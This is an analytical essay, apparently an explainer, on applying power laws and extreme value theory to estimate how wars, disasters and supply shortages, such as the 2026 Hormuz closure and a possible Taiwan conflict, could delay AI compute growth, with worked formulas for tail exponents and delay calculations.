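# Sizing rare shocks to AI progress with power laws and extreme value theory

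## Rare shocks, heavy tails and the AI forecasts that omit them

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a set of data, such as the highest flood in a century or the costliest hurricane on record. Hydrologists and insurers use it to estimate how large an event could be when they have seen few or none of that size. They often use power laws, which are distributions in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly as the size grows, so events many times larger than usual remain a practical possibility.

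The same methods can be used to estimate how much a war, a natural disaster or a financial crash could set back progress in artificial intelligence (AI). That progress depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which in turn depends on new chips, electricity and a great deal of investment. A shock can disrupt any of these. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* describes how a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could make it harder to power chip factories and data centres, leave the factories short of helium, and interrupt construction and investment in the Gulf. Labour and data, the other main inputs to AI, are much less exposed to such shocks.

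A conflict over Taiwan could do more damage, because TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, is based there. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post about AI forecasting, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much bleaker estimate, in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second period is nine times as long as the first, although the two estimates measure somewhat different things.

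### What the forecasts leave out

Two of the best-known quantitative models of AI progress leave out rare shocks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys compute, compute lets AI automate more tasks, automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in AI. A hypothetical planner steers this process to maximise the value of consumption over time and, in the basic version, foresees the whole path of automation.

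Users can switch on an option for uncertainty, which the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes in detail. The planner then starts with several candidate curves relating compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform, and discards the wrong ones as evidence arrives. The option covers uncertainty about how much AI can do with a given amount of compute, but not the risk of losing some of that compute or the factories that produce it.

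The paper's long list of limitations includes the absence of data constraints, the crude treatment of displaced workers and the lack of competing firms, but not the omission of wars, disasters or crashes. As future work, Epoch AI suggests explicitly modelling limits on electricity and advanced chip capacity, which would be a natural place to add a shock. For now, users could imitate a shock by capping large training runs or taxing hardware in the settings, but they would need another source for its probability. Epoch AI's user documentation calls the results "conditional forecasts" and distinguishes them from the organisation's own predictions. When Epoch AI launched the model, it advised against reading the results as precise quantities.

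The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), allows for slower growth in compute and labour as developers run up against limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. This is a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden loss of supply. The forecasters also adjusted the model's output by judgement. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved the median date for automated coding later by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. The post's account of the adjustments mentions neither war nor disaster.

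In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts would from then on describe what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted some earlier confusion. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now consider a conditional forecast more informative than trying to weigh how likely various levels of slowdown are.

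*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives only one example of a slowdown, government intervention. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attached a narrower condition to their November forecasts, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war that happened to destroy chip factories would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, so the November forecasts, read strictly, should allow for such a war. But the methods in the post's summary mostly extrapolate recent trends in research automation and have no term for one.

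The post on Taiwan accepts that it is "perfectly reasonable" to build a model without exogenous shocks, meaning shocks that originate outside the processes in the model. But it argues that forecasters should flag the omission clearly and, if the chance of such a shock is significant, estimate it. Most AI forecasts assume that any conflict with China would largely be about AI. This did little harm when many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027, because that left few years for a war to break out for other reasons. Once some of them had moved their expectations to the 2030s, the period in which advanced AI might arrive overlapped with the period in which China might act over Taiwan for reasons of its own. The post also calls for forecasts of AI progress that assume a war does occur, since the existing discussions were more than two years old.

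The author concedes that the timing argument should carry less weight with anyone confident that AI will reach the brink of superintelligence before 2030, and the AI Futures Project has since brought its dates forward. A shorter wait reduces the chance that a shock arrives first, but not the damage if one does, and the case for disclosure holds whatever the dates. Leaving shocks out does have an advantage, because other people can check an extrapolation of coding speed without first agreeing about the intentions of the Chinese leadership. But readers may easily mistake a conditional date for an unconditional one, as the forecasters' own earlier confusion suggests.

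### Frequency and severity

The post's two requests, for the likelihood of a war and for a forecast given a war, correspond to the distinction insurers routinely make between frequency, or how often shocks occur, and severity, or how large the loss is when one occurs. Estimating each requires different evidence. A long list of moderate events may be enough to estimate frequency quite well but still provide little evidence about the worst case.

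If shocks arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). At a rate of one every fifty years (λ = 0.02), the chance is about 6% over three years and 18% over ten.

Describing severity requires a whole distribution, because even one type of event can turn out in many ways. In the Taiwan case, a blockade might end in a settlement that leaves the factories intact, while a shooting war might destroy most of them. Let X be the loss from a shock, measured for instance in months of delay to AI progress. The survival function, P(X > x), gives the chance that the loss exceeds x. If P(X > 12) = 0.2, one shock in five delays progress by more than a year.

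Multiplying the two parts gives the rate of shocks above any chosen size, λ × P(X > x). If a shock happens every twenty years on average and one in five delays progress by more than a year, such delays occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per year. The chance of at least one in the next decade is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. These inputs are only illustrative, and the rate is harder to estimate for longer delays. For a delay of five or ten years, an analyst needs P(X > 60) or P(X > 120), but the historical record may contain no delay that long, in which case the answer depends on the shape of the survival function beyond the data.

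### The power law and its three exponents

In a power law, the survival function falls as x to a fixed negative power. The simplest version, the Pareto distribution, starts at a threshold u:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a), for x ≥ u.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller value means a heavier tail. The formula implies that doubling a loss of any size divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^a. If a = 1, a delay is half as likely to exceed two years as one year, and half as likely to exceed twenty years as ten.

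Real data rarely follow this formula over their whole range. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a more general definition, P(X > x) = L(x) x^(−a), where L is a "slowly varying" function, meaning that for any fixed k, the ratio L(kx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Small and middling losses can follow any pattern, provided that the power term dominates in the tail. Analysts therefore fit power laws only above a threshold.

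Researchers describe the same tail with three different numbers, which causes a good deal of confusion. Many papers, including most statistical studies of war, report the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. Differentiating the Pareto survival function and changing the sign gives the density:

p(x) = a u^a x^(−(a+1)).

The density exponent, α, is therefore a + 1. Extreme value theory uses a third number, the shape parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi). It belongs to the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold:

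P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. When y is large, the expression falls as y^(−1/ξ), so for a power-law tail ξ = 1/a. A shape parameter of zero corresponds to an exponential tail, and a negative one to losses with a finite upper limit.

| Tail exponent a | Density exponent α = a + 1 | Shape parameter ξ = 1/a | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
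| 1 | 2 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | finite | infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 0.33 | finite | finite |

Mixing up the conventions can lead to large errors. Suppose a study reports a density exponent of 2.5 and a reader takes it for the tail exponent. With the correct tail exponent, a = 1.5, one loss in 1,000 exceeds a hundred times the threshold. With the mistaken value, only one in 100,000 does, and the variance wrongly appears finite. Readers can't rely on the symbol to tell them which exponent is meant, since Taleb writes α for the tail exponent.

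### Ten and a hundred times the usual loss

One way to see how much the choice of distribution matters is to give several distributions the same median, the loss that half of all shocks exceed, and compare the chances of a loss ten or a hundred times as large. If the median shock delayed AI by one month, these would be delays of ten months and more than eight years. The normal distribution in the comparison is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, since losses cannot be negative. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and s is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

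| Distribution of losses | Above 10 times the median | Above 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (positive half) | 1 in 65 billion | about 1 in 10^990 |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 485,000 |
| Lognormal, s = 2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 94 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

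The normal and exponential distributions effectively rule out a loss of a hundred months. Under an exponential in which each additional month lost halves the chance, a hundred months means a hundred halvings. Under a power law, the chance falls by the same factor each time the loss grows tenfold, so going from one month to a hundred reduces it by that factor only twice.

How heavy the lognormal's tail looks depends on s. At a hundred times the median, it looks lighter than any of the power laws with s = 1, but heavier than all three with s = 2. The lognormal with s = 2 does eventually fall below them. It falls below the power law with a = 1 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand times the median, and below the one with a = 1.5 only beyond ten thousand times. Taleb calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics because it is thin-tailed at low variance and behaves like a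 very heavy-tailed distribution at high variance. A finding that losses follow a lognormal and not a power law is therefore not reassuring in itself, since the lognormal may imply the larger risk over the range that matters for AI.

Heavy tails also change how a large total loss arises. Under a normal distribution, a bad total is far more likely to come from two moderately bad events than from one extreme event. Taleb compares a deviation of six standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a billion, with two separate deviations of three standard deviations each, which together have a probability of about 1.8 in a million. Under the power law with a = 1.5, the single extreme event is more likely. The chance that one shock exceeds twenty times the median is about 1 in 180, whereas the chance that two given shocks both exceed ten times the median is about 1 in 4,000. If delays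 to AI follow such a distribution, the total delay over a few decades will depend mostly on the largest shock, and a forecaster who allows only for frequent small disruptions will miss most of the risk.

Heavy tails don't necessarily produce frequent large events. As Taleb points out, fattening the tails of a bell curve leaves more observations close to the centre. About 68% of observations from a normal distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean. With tails as heavy as those of financial markets, the share rises to between 75% and 95%. One would therefore expect a long run of quiet years whether the tails are heavy or normal.

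### What an infinite mean does to an average

The table of exponents lists an infinite mean for a ≤ 1. The mean is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability, and here that sum grows without limit even though each individual loss is finite.

If a = 1 and the threshold is one month, nine in ten shocks delay progress by one to ten months, and these contribute about 2.3 months to the mean. Shocks of 10 to 100 months are ten times rarer but roughly ten times larger, so they contribute another 2.3 months. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If a is below 1, each range contributes more than the one before it.

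An analyst can still compute the average of any actual record, but could mistake it for an estimate of a true mean that does not exist. The average reflects the largest loss to date and tends to rise as the record lengthens, because a longer record usually reaches further into the tail. With a = 0.5, doubling the number of observed shocks roughly doubles the average one should expect to find.

The average of past shocks can mislead even when the true mean is finite. For a = 1.5 and a threshold of one month, the true mean is three months, and almost a third of it comes from the 3% of shocks that delay progress by more than ten months. The chance that a record of twenty shocks contains none of these is slightly more than even. The average of such a record will tend to be near 2.1 months, with nothing in the record to show that this is too low.

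More data improve estimates of a heavy-tailed average only slowly. For quantities with finite variance, four times as many observations halve the typical error of an average. With a = 1.5, halving it takes about eight times as many. Taleb illustrates the problem with a = 1.13, which corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth. At that value it takes about 400 times as many observations, and no archive of wars or financial crises will ever grow that much.

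The variance is infinite whenever a ≤ 2, which makes the usual error bars unreliable too. A standard deviation calculated from the record is finite, but it is no more stable than the average is when a ≤ 1. Probabilities and medians do not have this problem. The chance that a shock delays AI by more than a year is well defined for every value of a, so it is safer to estimate than the average delay.

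## Choosing the event, the unit of loss and the record

To estimate the chance of a year's delay directly, an analyst would need a list of past shocks and the number of months each one delayed AI progress. Nobody has such a list. Developers have spent heavily on computing for AI for little more than a decade, and in that time no war or disaster has cut off much of the supply of advanced chips. The analyst therefore has to start from a record of some other kind of loss and convert it into months of delay.

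| Unit of loss | Available record | What the analyst must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Wars over several centuries | Whether the fighting affected chip factories, power supplies or investment |
| Money | Decades of disaster and insurance losses | Which assets the disaster destroyed, and how prices and wealth have changed since |
| Economic output | National accounts, for some countries over more than a century | Whether chips and AI investment fell by more or less than the rest of the economy |
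| Lost chip supply | A few recent shortages | How long the loss lasted, how large the existing stock was and how fast production recovered |
| Months of delay | Almost nothing | Nothing further |

The units lower in the table are closer to the question, but their records are much shorter. Deaths have the longest record but can be a poor guide to the effect on AI progress. A blockade of Taiwan could stop most exports of advanced chips without killing many people, while a civil war could kill hundreds of thousands in a country that makes no chips. Output is a compromise between relevance and length of record. Barro and Jin measure economic loss this way, as the proportional fall in a country's output or consumption per person during a disaster.

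The unit also affects how heavy the tail looks. Suppose losses X have tail exponent a and the delay to AI grows as X^c. The chance that the delay exceeds y then falls as y^(−a/c). For example, if deaths have a tail exponent of 1 and delay grows as the square root of deaths (c = 0.5), delay has a tail exponent of 2, so its mean is finite even though the mean for deaths is infinite. An analyst can't apply an exponent estimated from deaths to delays without specifying how delay depends on deaths.

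The analyst must also decide what counts as an event. An event can be defined by its cause, such as "an armed conflict that closes a major shipping route", or by its effect, such as "a fall of at least 10% in world output of AI chips, lasting three months". Defining events by cause brings in many conflicts that did AI no harm, which the analyst needs to estimate how often a conflict leads to any loss. Defining them by effect is more directly relevant to AI but gives a nearly empty list, because it leaves out every conflict in which the chip industry coped.

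### Between a lost input and lost compute

A shock usually reaches AI through several steps. It cuts the supply of an input such as gas or helium, chip factories make fewer chips, developers install less new compute, and AI milestones arrive later. The loss can shrink at every step, because companies can use stockpiles, pay more, or find another supplier.

Stocks delay the effect of an interruption. In the spring of 2026 South Korea said that it had enough helium to last through June, so an interruption that ended by then need not have affected its factories. Once a stock runs out, it gives no protection, however small the remaining shortage. Governments can also run stocks down in quiet years. The United States finished selling its federal helium reserve to an industrial gas company in 2024, and the reserve would have been useful in 2026.

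Profit margins let chipmakers keep buying inputs when prices rise. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives the example of an AI chip that Nvidia, the leading designer, sells for $40,000. With a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, about $10,000. If TSMC has an operating margin of 50%, making the chip costs it about $5,000. The companies could give up much of the $35,000 between that cost and the final price before production stopped being worthwhile.

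Electricity is a small part of TSMC's costs. The company used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price, that electricity would have cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of TSMC's revenue. If the price rose tenfold, the bill would still be under 30% of revenue, and TSMC could pay it from an operating margin of more than 50%. Epoch AI concluded that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories.

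Chipmakers can also take supplies from other users by outbidding them. According to one source that Epoch AI cites, semiconductors account for 24% of world helium use. Suppose the world loses 30% of its helium and chipmakers can outbid everyone else. The remaining 70% is almost three times what they need, so they still get their full supply. Under this simplified assumption, they run short only when the loss passes 76%, and a loss of 88% would halve their supply. Real markets are less flexible, since helium is hard to transport and governments may protect hospitals' supply. Even so, a moderate shortage may leave chip output unchanged while a larger one cuts it sharply, so the effects of moderate shocks are a poor guide to the effects of extreme ones.

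Data centres have thinner margins than chipmakers. Existing ones would probably keep running, because an Nvidia H100 chip uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and can earn more than $15,000 in rent. Planned data centres are more vulnerable. Epoch AI judged that a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia. But chips intended for a cancelled project can go elsewhere, so the world loses only the compute from chips that no other site can take.

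### The Hormuz closure: forecast and outcome

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about 30% of its helium, which came mainly from Qatar. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. The closure mattered for chips because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas, and because chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers.

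Epoch AI published its analysis on 10 April, two days after the United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire that had not yet reopened the strait. It forecast that chipmaking would probably continue even if the closure lasted many more months. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a one-year closure might raise European gas prices to almost four times their pre-war level. Prices would have to rise far more than that to stop a chip factory. If power ran short, Taiwan and South Korea would probably ration other industries first, and the US government might secure gas for Taiwan. For helium, Epoch AI relied partly on experts who had told the *New York Times* that chipmakers could outbid other users, although transport might be difficult.

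The analysis did rate the risk to the Gulf states' investment in AI as high, because they depend on income from oil and gas. But that investment is tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending on AI infrastructure may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. The forecast assumed that the war would not escalate dramatically. The author said they had no expertise in war or energy and were even less confident about helium.

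Two chipmakers, neither of them a neutral observer, also made forecasts, and they disagreed. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, said early in the war that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. In June the chief executive of Intel warned that helium could become a bottleneck for AI chips. Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, thought China's export ban might bear out that warning.

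The helium shortage lasted, and prices rose. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a continuing world shortage in mid-October, seven months after Iranian strikes on a Qatari gas facility. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, would raise its helium prices by over 30% on average from July.

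Taiwan had been especially exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Buyers switched suppliers quickly, and by mid-July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, as Wang reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Their chip factories now depended heavily on the United States instead, a drawback Wang pointed out in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

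Other governments made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July. In *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, Hsiao (2026) interpreted the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks in the Middle East to ease soon. The war, the Russian controls and the Chinese ban belong together as a single event, because entering them as separate shocks would treat related events as independent.

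By November, no chip factory was yet known to have closed for lack of helium. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, who had not heard of any companies shutting down plants. This is weak evidence, because a factory can reduce output without closing, and the industry's trade association did not respond to Marketplace before its deadline. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, did report that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted allocations.

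Sales of AI chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and its data-centre revenue rose by 110% to $107.6 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that total revenue was up 20% on the previous quarter and that Nvidia expected about $130 billion in the next one. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, at the top of the 70–75% range that Epoch AI had cited in April, so higher gas and helium costs had not visibly reduced it.

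These results fit Epoch AI's forecast and are hard to reconcile with a large fall in the supply of AI chips. But they can't show that the war had no effect, because revenue depends on prices as well as quantities, chips take months to make, and nobody knows how much Nvidia would have sold without the war. An analyst compiling a record of delays should therefore enter this one as "too small to detect so far" rather than zero. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because they know only the range that contains the true value.

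### Bloomberg's Taiwan scenarios

A conflict over Taiwan would disrupt a much later stage of the supply chain, the production of the chips themselves. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics published five scenarios for the next five years, from a war between the United States and China to a lasting peace. It estimated that losing access to Taiwan's factories would remove 62% of the world's supply of leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced kind of processor, and 31% of less advanced ones. Both estimates are based on 2024 production capacity.

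For the two worst scenarios, the economists assumed how far output would fall in the industries that use chips, then calculated the effect on gross domestic product (GDP). The table separates these assumptions from the results.

| | Blockade | US–China war |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Assumed: fall in output of industries using less advanced chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
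| Assumed: duration | one year | one year |
| Result: fall in world GDP, first year | 5.3% | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| Result: fall in Chinese GDP, first year | 8.9% | 11% |
| Result: fall in US GDP, first year | 3.2% | 6.6% |

The model treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops, so output falls in line with chip supply. Stockpiles could reduce the damage, but it could be larger if manufacturers can't replace particular Taiwanese chips. In the extreme case where every industry that depends on chips shuts down, the modelled cost of a war rises from 9.6% of world GDP to more than 15%. Bloomberg Economics listed the replacement of lost Taiwanese output as a key uncertainty in an earlier version, which put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion.

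The one-year duration is a simplification. Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a blockade to end well within a year. But companies would use up their chip inventories within weeks, and factories idled by a blockade might need months to resume exports. Destroyed factories would take longer to replace, and an estimate of first-year costs leaves out most of that delay.

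Bloomberg Economics judges both scenarios unlikely. It considers a further rise in tensions short of a major crisis more likely than either, and estimates that this would cost the world only 0.2% of GDP in the first year. The war would cost 48 times as much, so a record of past tensions over Taiwan would contain almost no direct evidence about the size of that loss.

Estimates of Taiwan's importance depend on which chips an analyst counts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), a Washington think tank, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92%, while Bloomberg puts its share of leading-edge chips at 62%. Taiwan's share of all semiconductors is 18%. The 92% figure may be the better guide for AI, since Epoch AI describes TSMC as handling nearly all leading-edge manufacturing. ITIF measures the damage as a 59% increase in US logic chip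 prices, while the Rhodium Group, a research firm, counts trade at risk, including more than $270 billion of Chinese trade that could suffer from a loss of bank financing alone. Neither measure can be converted into lost compute without a further model.

A chip supply shock would hurt China more than the United States, its main rival in AI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 report by Daniel Carey, who traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Carey estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, the fall in GDP is 2.8 times as large in China as in the United States. In its war scenario the ratio is only 1.7, perhaps partly because China stops exporting its own chips, which cushions its industry and deepens the shortage elsewhere.

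These ratios describe whole economies. The United States has a disproportionate share of the world's AI data centres, so it could lose more AI compute than China even if its GDP fell by less.

### From lost chips to months of delay

Most shocks to chip production stop new chips from arriving but leave existing ones running. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld said that without TSMC, companies have only the chips they already own and cloud computing "basically stops growing". Estimating the delay therefore requires comparing the chips that never arrive with the existing stock.

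Suppose the world's stock of AI compute starts the year at 100 and normally triples, reaching 300 by the end. If a shock removes 60% of the 200 that would have been added, only 80 is added and the stock reaches 180. Once tripling resumes, growing from 180 to 300 takes ln(300/180)/ln 3 = 0.465 years, or about 5.6 months. From then on, the world reaches every level of compute 5.6 months later than it would have without the shock.

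More generally, if the stock grows by a factor g each year and a shock removes a share f of one year's additions, the delay in months is

D = 12 × ln[g / (1 + (g − 1)(1 − f))] / ln g.

| Share of the year's additions lost | Stock at year's end (instead of 300) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 2.4 months |
| 60% | 180 | 5.6 months |
| 75% | 150 | 7.6 months |
| 92% | 116 | 10.4 months |
| 100% | 100 | 12 months |

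The growth rate of compute makes little difference to the delay. With a loss of 60%, the delay is 6.2 months if compute normally doubles each year and 5.2 months if it quadruples. The definition of an advanced chip matters more. For a year-long interruption, Bloomberg's 62% share for Taiwan gives a delay of 5.8 months, and ITIF's 92% gives 10.4 months. Duration also matters, since a 62% loss lasting only three months would cause a delay of about 1.8 months.

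If normal growth resumes as soon as an interruption ends, even a total loss of new chips delays progress by no more than the length of the interruption. Very long delays must therefore come from long interruptions, slow recoveries or damage to existing compute. The share of supply lost cannot exceed 100%, and quantities with such a limit need their own statistical treatment. The delay could still be long, because a broken industry could take many years to rebuild.

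The speed of recovery can change the delay by as much as the original loss. If compute only doubled in the year after the 60% loss, the stock would reach 360 instead of 900, and the delay would grow from 5.6 to 10 months. If manufacturers caught up and the stock quadrupled, it would reach 720 and the delay would shrink to 2.4 months.

The calculation ignores several other factors. A war might destroy data centres as well as chip factories, and losing half the existing stock of chips would by itself undo 7.6 months of growth at the assumed rate. Old chips also wear out, which matters more when replacements stop arriving. A financial crash could reduce the money available for new chips even after factories had recovered. Researchers could offset some of the loss by continuing to improve algorithms with the compute they had, although many of their experiments need a lot of it.

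It also treats all compute as if it served the same purpose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Suppose they planned to use 75 of the expected 300 units, a 25% share. If only 180 units were available, they could still get their 75 by raising their share to about 42%, provided they could afford to outbid other users. Frontier research might then continue on schedule while the whole shortage fell on those other users.

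The logarithm in the formula also affects the tail. Let R be the ratio of planned to actual compute after a shock, and suppose that R follows a power law with a threshold of 1, so P(R > r) = r^(−a). A delay exceeds t years when R exceeds 3^t, which has probability 3^(−at), so delays follow an exponential distribution. With a = 1, the probability of exceeding a given delay falls by a factor of three for each year added to it. The same events can therefore be correctly described as heavy-tailed in the compute ratio and thin-tailed in years of delay.

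### Errors in assembling the record

Percentages make it easy to mix units by accident. The Hormuz closure removed 20% of LNG, but a smaller share of all natural gas, because much of the world's gas is never shipped as a liquid. Taiwan's 88% dependence on Qatar is a share of rare gas imports, Bloomberg's 62% is a share of capacity for one class of chip, and Bloomberg's 9.6% is a share of world GDP. If an analyst fitted a power law to these numbers together, the exponent would be meaningless. Every entry should measure the same loss, over a stated period, as a share of the same total.

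Another error is to choose the definition of an event after seeing the outcomes. An analyst who wants AI to look vulnerable could leave out the Iran war because it never became a chip shock, or could include every closed shipping lane to make the industry look resilient. Either definition can work if the analyst uses it for both frequency and severity. For example, a fifty-year record might contain five conflicts that delayed AI by 0, 0, 0, 1 and 6 months. Counting all five gives a rate of 0.1 per year and an average delay of 1.4 months, or 0.14 months of delay per year. Counting only the two that caused a delay gives a rate of 0.04 and an average of 3.5 months, which is also 0.14 months per year. But combining the rate from the long list with the average from the short one gives 0.35, which is 2.5 times the correct figure. Writing down the definition, the starting date and the minimum loss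 before collecting any data makes this mistake less likely.

The Iran war also shows the danger of treating an upstream shortage as lost compute. Counting the 30% loss of helium as a 30% loss of new chips for a year would give a delay of 2.4 months, but after eight months nobody had reported a factory closure, and Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year. It would be just as mistaken to infer that AI developers could absorb an interruption to TSMC's own output as easily. Chipmakers could get through the helium shortage because other users were consuming most of the supply, whereas AI developers would have far fewer other buyers to displace at TSMC.

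## Fitting a power law and testing whether it holds

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the most widely used procedure for testing whether a power law describes a set of data, such as a list of comparable losses. The analyst estimates the exponent, chooses the threshold above which the power law applies, tests whether the fitted power law could plausibly have produced the data, and compares it with rival distributions.

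### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the exponent that makes the observed losses most probable. If the threshold x_min is known, the estimate of the density exponent is

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

where the x_i are the n losses at or above the threshold and the hat marks an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about (α̂ − 1)/√n. The tail exponent a is α − 1, so its estimate is n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), with the same standard error.

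The formula works because the logarithm of the ratio of a power-law loss to the threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The average of these logarithms therefore estimates 1/a, the shape parameter ξ. Extreme value statisticians call this average the Hill estimator, and the maximum likelihood estimate of a is its reciprocal.

The table shows a power law fitted to ten invented losses of 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 40, 60, 100, 250 and 900, with and without the largest, using a threshold of 10. The probabilities apply to a loss that has already reached the threshold.

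| | All ten losses | Without the loss of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Σ ln(x_i/10) | 15.40 | 10.90 |
| Density exponent α̂ | 1.65 | 1.83 |
| Standard error | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Tail exponent | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Chance of a loss above 1,000 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Chance of a loss above 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The largest loss, 900, by itself more than doubles the estimated chance of a loss above 1,000 and more than triples the chance of one above 10,000. Its exact size matters much less, because the fit uses its logarithm. Doubling it to 1,800 would lower the tail exponent only from 0.65 to 0.62.

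Sampling error is even larger. For all ten losses, an exact 95% confidence interval for the tail exponent runs from 0.31 to 1.11. The corresponding interval for the chance of a loss above 1,000 is 0.6% to 24%. Both estimates in the table imply an infinite mean, but the interval for the exponent also includes values above 1, for which the mean is finite.

The simple formulas are also slightly inaccurate in small samples. Exact results from Clauset and colleagues show that, with ten losses, the estimated tail exponent is on average 11% too high and its true spread is 24% wider than the standard error formula gives. Correcting the bias lowers the exponent to 0.58 and raises the chance of a loss above 1,000 to 6.8%. As a rule of thumb, Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 losses above the threshold, far more than any list of shocks to chip supply would contain.

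### Why a straight line on a log-log plot misleads

A power law forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, because ln P(X > x) equals a constant minus the exponent a times ln x. Since Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, many researchers have fitted a line to such a plot by ordinary regression and read the exponent from its slope.

The ten losses show how a close regression fit can mislead. Plotting each loss against the share of losses at least as large gives a line with a slope of −0.51. The line accounts for 99.9% of the variance, and the regression's standard error is only 0.005. Yet the maximum likelihood estimate of the tail exponent is 0.65, with a standard error forty times as large. The regression line implies an almost 10% chance of a loss above 1,000, nearly double the maximum likelihood figure.

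The regression error is so small because the usual formula assumes that the points vary independently. Points on a cumulative plot don't, because the share of losses above 40 includes all those above 60. Histograms avoid this overlap, but their tails are very noisy. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman (2005) plotted a histogram of a million random numbers, and even then the bins furthest out contained few observations or none.

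Clauset and colleagues measured the resulting bias by drawing 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood estimated the exponent at 2.50. Lines fitted to histograms gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the choice of bins, with standard errors of 0.05 or less. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution came much closer, at 2.48 and 2.49. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, had also found that graphical fits were biased and that maximum likelihood was far more robust.

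A straight plot is also poor evidence that the data follow a power law. When Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three looked roughly straight.

### Choosing the threshold

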